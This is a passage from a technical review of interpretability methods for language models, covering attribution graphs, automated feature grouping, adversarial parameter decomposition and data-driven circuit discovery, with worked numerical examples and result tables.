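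Other tests were more favourable. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. But some of this agreement is automatic. During each ablation, they held the MLP outputs of the next few layers at values computed in advance from the CLT, so direct effects within those layers had to match the graph.

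The model's final output is a better test, and an addition problem gave mixed results. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it wasn't precise enough to predict the digit.

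Arora and colleagues also found evidence for the two-step Dallas route without using a transcoder. The neurons they picked out in Llama 3.1 8B fell into the same categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. These neurons are part of the original model, so the result can't come from a CLT's substitute computation. But the team knew which categories to expect and studied a different model, so the result supports the two-step account more than it supports Haiku's CLT. Arora and colleagues also criticise the earlier comparison with neurons, which set weakly active neurons to zero, and say that Ameisen and colleagues should have run their tracing method on unaltered neurons. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much a CLT adds.

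### Open tools and attempts to trace attention

Anthropic released tools for other researchers in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the library *circuit-tracer* produces attribution graphs for popular open-weights models and lets users set features to any value to see how the output changes. The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath presented replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

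*CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training CLTs, but some projects use simpler single-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a set of these for Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text. Human experts still derived the final circuits from the graphs.

Explaining attention requires another kind of edge. A head's attention score depends on both the current position and the earlier one. If the features at the two positions have strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score is approximately

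$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,d_j)$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the matrix with which the head compares positions. Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the Aunt Sally example, an informative pair would be "this word is Aunt" at the current position and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". But if each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens.

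Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added these interactions to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looked instead for small subspaces that account for a head's attention scores. The interpretable subspaces it found in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B were for mechanisms that earlier research had already demonstrated.

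### Grouping features automatically

Grouping features by hand limits how many graphs researchers can study. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a full graph takes one to two hours. Several methods now automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their activations on extra prompts that a language model writes about the same subject.

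*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their roles in the computation. For each neuron, it measures how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. It then compares neurons on both measures and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Using the harmonic mean helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer. The method then forms the groups with spectral clustering and uses language models to describe them.

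They tested this on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one cluster, labelled "capital city first token", to zero made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Doing the same to a "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the 64 clusters had little effect on their own. These results are easier to interpret than those on Haiku because the clusters were only set to zero, not multiplied by negative numbers. The researchers still chose the number of clusters and supplied a set of similar questions.

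The method also worked on a less familiar behaviour, in which the model sometimes gave harmful medical advice in response to a prompt about forgotten pills. Setting a cluster of 13 neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. It also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so the intervention did more than disable a safety response.

Patel and colleagues used a simpler approach. They asked GPT-5 mini to group the features in a graph, given short descriptions of the features, the prompt, and the three most likely outputs. They tested this on 100 questions similar to the Dallas one, using single-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 graphs. In two others it missed the features for that step, and the remaining graph had no such features. Each graph cost about five cents.

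GPT-5 mini can presumably infer from the prompt that the intermediate step is Texas, which may bias it towards finding a "Texas" group. The intervention results are therefore more important. Suppressing the intermediate groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength raised it. The approach worked less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position.

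Patel and colleagues then tried a search in which nobody chose the prompts by hand. They took 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had their graphs annotated, and used another language model to select ten for people to check. They considered two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained many features for rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning, but "North Fork" is a common river name, so the features might reflect only the next word. Automation reduced the work of searching, but people still had to define what counts as interesting and judge the results.

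### Describing features from weights and circuits

An attribution graph is only as clear as the descriptions of its features, which usually come from texts that activate them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed two alternatives for transcoders. The first, WeightLens, needs neither a text dataset nor a language model to write descriptions. It relies on the fact that the direct connection between two features in different layers is the source's strength times a fixed number:

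$$a_s\,(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t})$$

The number in brackets depends only on the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. WeightLens compares a feature's encoder direction with every token's embedding and picks out unusually strong matches. It also adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features that have unusually strong connections to this one. It then runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the feature.

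The final check is necessary because a large weight may never matter in practice. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights in their CLT connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It works for features that respond to particular words, as many in early layers do, but not for features that depend on context.

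CircuitLens addresses the second kind. For each text that activates a feature, it traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention and hides the rest. It can also identify which generated words the feature promoted. One Gemma feature was active on various nouns with no obvious connection. Tracing showed that it responded to things already mentioned in the text or marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former".

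CircuitLens also groups a feature's examples by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to activating it, then has a language model describe each group. In Gemma, features averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and around three in layers 12 and 21. A single label in an attribution graph may therefore cover several ways of activating the same feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature affected the output in the way its description implied. Scores were low for both methods and for the standard descriptions used for comparison. They attribute the low scores to redundancy, since other features can compensate when one changes, and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead.

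## Decomposing the model's weights

A cross-layer transcoder can match the outputs of a model's MLPs while computing them differently. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the model's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Any subset of them also adds up to weights the same architecture could run. The approach also works on attention layers, which transcoders leave out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose all the attention and MLP weights of a language model. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

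VPD grew out of two methods from 2025. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, in which each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed an enormous amount of memory. Users had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and the method ranked the parts with gradient-based scores, which can be poor estimates of importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to small pieces of individual weight matrices and replaced the gradient scores with learned estimates of importance, which were checked by ablating pieces by random amounts. This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but the paper did not try it on a language model.

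### Subcomponents

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. VPD writes the matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one piece of the matrix. It responds to one input direction, $V_c$, and produces output in one direction, $U_c$. For example, if $V_c$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the input is (3, 1), the subcomponent's activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If $U_c$ is (2, −1), the output is 2.6 × (2, −1) = (5.2, −2.6). An input perpendicular to $V_c$ produces no output.

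A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. The remainder, $\Delta$, is what the subcomponents don't account for, and it makes the sum exact, much as error nodes do in a sparse feature circuit. But VPD requires that removing the remainder not change the model's output, whereas feature circuits often depend on their error nodes.

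### Causal importance

Most subcomponents produce some output on most inputs, so a nonzero activation doesn't mean the model needs the subcomponent. VPD therefore gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means all of it has to stay.

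Measuring these values directly would take too many runs, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second network to predict them from the model's activations. Although the subcomponents are simple, the rule for deciding when they matter is complex. The second network's dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model being decomposed.

To ablate a subcomponent, VPD multiplies it by a mask

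$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

The mask is always 1 if $g$ is 1, and can take any value from 0 to 1 if $g$ is 0. For example, if $g$ is 0.4 and $r$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. Ideally, the model's output stays the same whatever values of $r$ are chosen for the subcomponents and the remainder.

### Removing parts in any combination

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once. Suppose two parts outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3 to the logit of "her", and the rest of the model contributes 2:

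| Parts removed | Logit of "her" |
|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 |
| Both | 2 |
| Only the +3 part | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Only the −3 part | 2 + 3 = 5 |

VPD counts two parts of a model as causally important when removing either one alone changes the output, even if removing both changes nothing. The usual test would count neither as important because removing both has no effect, so it would not predict what happens when only one is changed.

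This stricter requirement also rules out explanations that have nothing to do with the model. For example, a decomposition could have a separate set of weights for each training text, chosen only to give the right output on that text, plus one last set that makes the total equal the model's real weights. This is just a lookup table, but it passes perfectly if the only test is to keep a text's own set and remove all the others. It fails when the removal has to work in any combination, because switching some of the other sets back on would ruin the output.

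The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single texts. If one text needs parts A and B, and another needs B and C, a model with A, B and C should still handle both.

### The five losses

Nobody can test every combination of masks. Random masks cover typical cases but seldom hit the worst ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could afterwards find masks that made the output worse than random. VPD therefore adds adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser adjusts the values of $r$ step by step to change the model's output as much as possible. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

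| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most harmful masks found | Makes unimportant parts removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Keeps typical ablations accurate and stops training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance values | Leaves few parts necessary for each token |
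| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important at many positions | Separates unrelated mechanisms that share a part |
| Remainder penalty | The squared size of $\Delta$ | Makes the subcomponents themselves add up to the model's weights |

Both reconstruction losses use KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. These losses would be lowest if every subcomponent had an importance of 1, but the importance minimality loss would be lowest if every importance were 0, so training has to find a compromise between them.

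Frequency minimality is needed because a single rank-one subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms. If $s$ is the sum of a subcomponent's importance values over a batch of text, this loss is proportional to $s \log_2(1+s)$. (In practice, both minimality losses raise each importance value to a power.) Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 500 positions, half of them for one mechanism and half for another. Splitting it into two subcomponents with 250 positions each leaves the importance minimality loss at 500. But it lowers the frequency minimality loss, because the formula gives 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 250 × log₂ 251 ≈ 3,986 for the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best measure of simplicity.

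### Decomposing a four-layer model

The team trained a four-layer transformer on part of The Pile. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which are the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer and the two matrices of each MLP. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were still in use after training. The model needs an average of 205 of these at each token position, or about 2%.

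To see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture, the researchers removed the remainder and measured the prediction loss under different masks:

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

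The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Keeping only the necessary subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, which is like cutting the probability of every correct token by a fifth. The resulting model predicts text only as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The missing performance may include the subtler abilities that researchers most want to explain.

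The table leaves out adversarial masks, which do more damage.

### Comparisons with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLPs at once, and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP, or the total number of parameters in those parts.

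But the methods had different training objectives. VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The result then depended on the inputs that each transcoder received. These could be clean activations from the original model, or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. The rises in loss were:

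| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. This suggests they learned to compensate for particular errors instead of learning what each MLP does. VPD's consistency across conditions is better evidence for it than its lower loss in the original comparison.

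To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent or feature was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to pick out the odd one. VPD's subcomponents scored better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. They scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The researchers justify this cutoff by pointing out that removing those weakly important subcomponents hardly changes the loss.

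VPD had a clearer advantage on feature splitting. Larger transcoders used more features, almost in proportion to their size, but VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even as the team varied the number available from half to four times the original. This count is lower than 9,972 because it includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens. In a small single-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for VPD at the same size ratio.

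Although the number of subcomponents is stable, the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. The team repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28. Ordinary transcoders were much more consistent, at 0.81 for single-layer ones and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, there is reason to be cautious about treating any particular subcomponent as *the* mechanism for a behaviour.

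### Attention computations spread across heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the name movers. But subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer, and in this model most of them do. Each query subcomponent combines with each key subcomponent to contribute to a head's attention score:

$$(V_Q \cdot x_q)\,(U_Q^{\top} R\, U_K)\,(V_K \cdot x_k)$$

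Here $x_q$ is the vector at the current position, $x_k$ is the vector at an earlier one, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. $U_Q$ and $U_K$ are the parts of the output directions that belong to that head. The whole score is the sum of the contributions of all pairs. In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents are in use, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to inspect.

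One pair in this layer handles attention to recent tokens. Its query subcomponent is important at 97% of positions and its key subcomponent at almost all of them. The pair's contribution is strongest at short distances and is spread across several heads, including a typical "previous token head", which gives most of its attention to the preceding token. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. Studying only the previous token head would therefore have missed the other heads' part in this mechanism.

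The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and common linking words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. This could help the model close brackets or continue lists, though the researchers did not trace how later layers use the information.

A third example shows why activation and causal importance differ. One query subcomponent activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". This is because a query affects attention only if a matching key occurs earlier in the text. Two key subcomponents match this query, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". The mechanism is crude, because a verb late in a passage can direct attention to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.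 The evidence for this example and for the boundary mechanism comes from the weights and attention patterns, and is weaker than the causal evidence for attention to recent tokens.

### The princess who lost her crown

VPD learns its subcomponents from raw text, but a person must still choose a prompt and a target output to trace a behaviour. In "The princess lost her crown", for example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find out why it predicts "her", Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importance values for this one prediction, making as many of them zero as possible. The subcomponents with nonzero values became the nodes of a graph.

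They scored the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$\left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{\!*} a_s\, g_s$$

where $a$ is a subcomponent's activation and the asterisk means that the gradient excludes routes through other subcomponents. Unlike the edges in a transcoder's attribution graph, these are estimates, because the gradient passes through the model's nonlinear functions. They show which parts influence which, but not the function that connects them.

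The team built this graph in two ways. In the simple version, they removed everything outside the graph at once, and only six subcomponents were needed. In the stricter version, the graph also had to withstand random and adversarial masks, and it needed 150. They then tested both graphs under all three kinds of mask:

| Graph | Everything outside removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
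| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP, and carries information about gender to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other starts at "lost" and uses the third MLP to promote pronouns that could follow a verb. Both paths make sense. The six subcomponents still produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing the last subcomponent of the gender path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".

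This circuit is tiny and readable, and it gives the right word a higher probability than the model itself does, so it would be excellent by the usual standards. But the optimiser took only four steps to find masks for the other subcomponents that reduced the probability of "her" to almost nothing. Using random masks while building the graph produced a graph of 14 subcomponents that failed just as badly.

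The high probability of 0.895 is a reason for caution. The full model has some parts that promote other words and some that suppress those words. Removing all of these parts at once leaves "her" with little competition, but removing only the suppressing parts can make another word more likely than "her". This is the same problem as in the +3 and −3 example, with many more parts.

The researchers repeated the analysis for "The prince lost his crown". The stricter graph had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions among the 150 for the princess prompt. The simple graph again had six, but its gender path was less specific, responding to both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with these six, the model predicted "his", which suggests it predicts male pronouns unless something indicates otherwise.

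### What small circuits leave out

A study of closing brackets gives more direct evidence that ordinary ablation can hide necessary parts. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer, first from the full model and then from a graph they had built with adversarial masks:

| Where the team removed the group | Probability of ">" |
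|---|---|
| Full model | 0.015 |
| Graph, with everything outside it removed | About 1.000 |
| Graph, with adversarial masks outside it | 0.021 |

The full model needs this group, although ordinary ablation made it look irrelevant. Adversarial ablation gave nearly the right answer. The full-model test is more convincing than the princess result alone because it doesn't depend on unusual masks.

The same problem could affect most of the circuits described so far. ACDC, edge pruning and sparse feature circuits all test a circuit by giving everything outside it one fixed set of replacement values. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem wherever researchers select parts of a network without adversarial tests. But they didn't run such tests on circuits of attention heads or SAE features, so their work doesn't show how badly those would fail.

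A small circuit that fails the test can still be useful. The six princess subcomponents match the strongest paths in the 150-part graph almost exactly. The comparison also favours the larger graph, because the team built it to withstand the kind of masks used in the test. A small circuit found by ordinary ablation can correctly identify the main route to an answer, but it does not show that the rest of the model is irrelevant or predict the effect of changing other parts.

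Even the larger graph is incomplete, because under adversarial masks it gives "her" a lower probability than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues explained only its main paths. A graph for one pronoun in a four-layer model already has 150 nodes, so a complete explanation of a harder behaviour in a larger model could be very long.

### How much robustness to require

The full decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one. In this test, the optimiser had to use the same values of $r$ for all 128 texts in a batch:

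| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 320 steps, the model assigns almost no probability to the words it originally predicted. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore destroys the output, so the decomposition is much further from the ideal than its ordinary prediction loss suggests.

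However, perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 of them each randomly add either +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. If an optimiser removes every negative contribution and keeps the roughly 500 positive ones, the total becomes about 5. The output changes greatly even though no single mechanism mattered. Requiring perfect robustness would therefore mean classifying all 1,000 as important.

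The test uses the same mask values for a whole batch because masks that exploit the noise on one text are unlikely to do the same on 127 others, whereas a systematic flaw should show up on many texts. The princess test had only one prompt, so the team limited the search to subcomponents that were already active on it.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose requiring only as much robustness as people need for the ablations and edits they plan to make. That is sensible for engineering, but it leaves no fixed set of causally important parts. A longer search, for example, would probably have given the princess graph more than 150 nodes.

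### Decomposing only what one task uses

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduces a version that needs less compute, for a chosen set of inputs. A person supplies examples of a task, but no answers, contrasting examples or measure of success.

Training uses these examples alongside ordinary text. On the examples, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output while an optimiser removes varying amounts of the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully active and contains everything the task doesn't need. Without the ordinary text, the subcomponents could behave arbitrarily on inputs other than the examples.

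They tested this on CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, using the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. On CSS, the outputs of a model made only of these subcomponents were fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On other programming languages and English, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat one word.

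However, the subcomponents depend on the chosen examples. The method found 77 subcomponents for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. If several mechanisms always operate together on the examples, the method can merge them into one. The researchers also applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, and used the subcomponents to edit the model's completions of the two prompts.

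Vigouroux and Sharkey also point out that parameter decomposition in general can miss redundant mechanisms, as ordinary circuit tests can. Adversarial ablation doesn't prevent this, because removing any amount of one mechanism has no effect while the other is present. They trained a toy network to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They also found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition misses duplicates. VPD can therefore detect parts that cancel each other but may overlook backups like those Wang and colleagues found among the name movers.

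### Tests on larger models

The four-layer model is tiny by current standards, and an outside test casts doubt on how well VPD scales. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They used a similar odd-one-out test for interpretability, in which guessing gives a score of 0.20:

| Model | VPD | The researchers' own method |
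|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

VPD's score stayed near chance on the two largest models even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance values, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done. But Cao's team was testing a rival to its own method, VPD is sensitive to several training settings, and a test on a single matrix is weak evidence about a decomposition of the whole model. The result shows that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but it might still work on them.

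They suspect that VPD has trouble in deep models because it learns about each matrix only through the model's final output. Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns from each matrix's own output. It also pairs every weight part with a sparse feature of the model's activations, much like an SAE feature, and uses the part only when that feature is active. This makes the parts easier to label and the training easier to scale.

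ASPD also lacks VPD's main safeguard, because it removes all inactive parts together and does not require them to be removable in other combinations. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's ablation and weight-matching losses to a closely related method, but these generally made the results worse. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so ASPD, like a transcoder, may reproduce outputs by a route the model doesn't use. Their tests of removing parts directly from the weights were encouraging, but they did not report an adversarial test like the one the six-part princess graph failed.

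## Finding several mechanisms behind one task or one prompt

A circuit found from many examples describes what the model does on average across them. If the model handles some examples differently from others, a single circuit can combine several mechanisms, as happened with both labelled clusters from Pythia-70M. Several studies from 2026 therefore use the model's computation to group examples. Some compare the prompts of a task, and another compares the answers the model might give to a single prompt.

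### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, began by mixing two tasks on purpose. In one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to add two numbers. In the other, called entity binding, it had to remember which object was in which box. Given "The coin is in box A, the lamp is in box B. Box A contains the", it should answer "coin". The researchers scored every edge with the averaged gradients of Hanna and colleagues, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

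| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model uses largely different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the circuit from the mixture works on both and is no larger, so someone who saw only its scores could easily mistake it for one general mechanism.

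The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it is mostly a merger of the two single-task circuits. Of these edges, 28% also appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small with two tasks, indirect object identification and continuing a repeated sequence of names. The circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect objects, but a circuit found from an even mixture of prompts scored 0.63 on both tasks. When only 30% of the mixture was indirect object prompts, the circuit still reached 88% of the faithfulness of one found from indirect object prompts alone.

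A circuit found on a mix of two tasks doesn't always work on both. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding and used first-order scores, which take less compute, the resulting circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. So a circuit could have a high average score on such a dataset and still fail to explain a group of its examples.

### What averaging hides

The merger happens because these methods score each edge on every example and then average the scores. Suppose half the examples are additions, half are entity-binding prompts, and three edges have these scores:

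| Edge | Score on addition | Score on entity binding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A threshold of 0.25 keeps all three edges. Edges B and C have the same average, although only C matters for both tasks. Testing the circuit's faithfulness doesn't reveal this difference, because keeping edge B does little harm to addition.

### Variants of the same task

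Few researchers would mix sums with sentences about boxes by accident, so the more practical question is whether one task can involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of people or objects, the wording, or the kind of label. Eight of the entity-binding variants, for example, listed eight objects and differed only in which one the prompt asked about.

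For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, then tested it on related variants. The shortfall of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on test prompts $D$. A circuit failed to transfer if its shortfall was larger than a noise threshold. To set the threshold, the team repeatedly drew two random samples from the same test prompts and measured how far apart the two faithfulness scores were. The threshold was the gap that 95% of these comparisons stayed within, typically about 0.06.

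They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the last, while the circuit for the last object scored 0.93 on those questions. The circuit for the last object also scored 1.22 on questions about the first, higher than the 0.80 scored by the circuit for the first object. The two kinds of question might use different mechanisms that partly overlap, or one mechanism might include the other.

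Some circuits may also fail because they perform poorly even on their own variant. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects had a faithfulness of 0.41 on its own variant, while the circuit for eight objects scored 1.55 on the same prompts. Other failures are tiny. Two pairs of addition variants count as one-way, although no addition circuit fell short by more than about 0.03.

The noise threshold also accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts, not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one-way pairs, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.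 The circuits in a typical one-way pair therefore overlap almost as much as two circuits found for the same variant.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Three involve questions about the last object in a list. Another three, one in each model, compare indirect object prompts that use names with prompts that use labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls for this pair were 0.27 and 0.13. These failures support the claim that one task can involve several mechanisms, but they don't show that most tasks do.

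### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues' solution, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), sorts the prompts into groups and then finds a circuit for each group. They tested a version with five steps:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Record a 1 for these edges and a 0 for the rest.
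3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on each group.

For example, if four edges have scores of 6.0, −3.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the absolute values add up to 10. The first three account for 9.95, so the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. This prevents a few very large scores from dominating the comparison, but it discards the signs, so two prompts can look alike even if an edge helps the answer on one and hurts it on the other.

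The approach resembles gradient clustering but uses edge scores instead of weight gradients. On mixtures of different tasks, it produced seven groups in GPT-2 small, seven in Qwen and eleven in Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, each group's circuit was faithful mainly to its own task, whereas circuits from random groups of the same sizes were about equally faithful to both tasks.

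Separating variants of a single task was a harder test. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups matched the variants closely. All the indirect object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed this separation in two of the seven.

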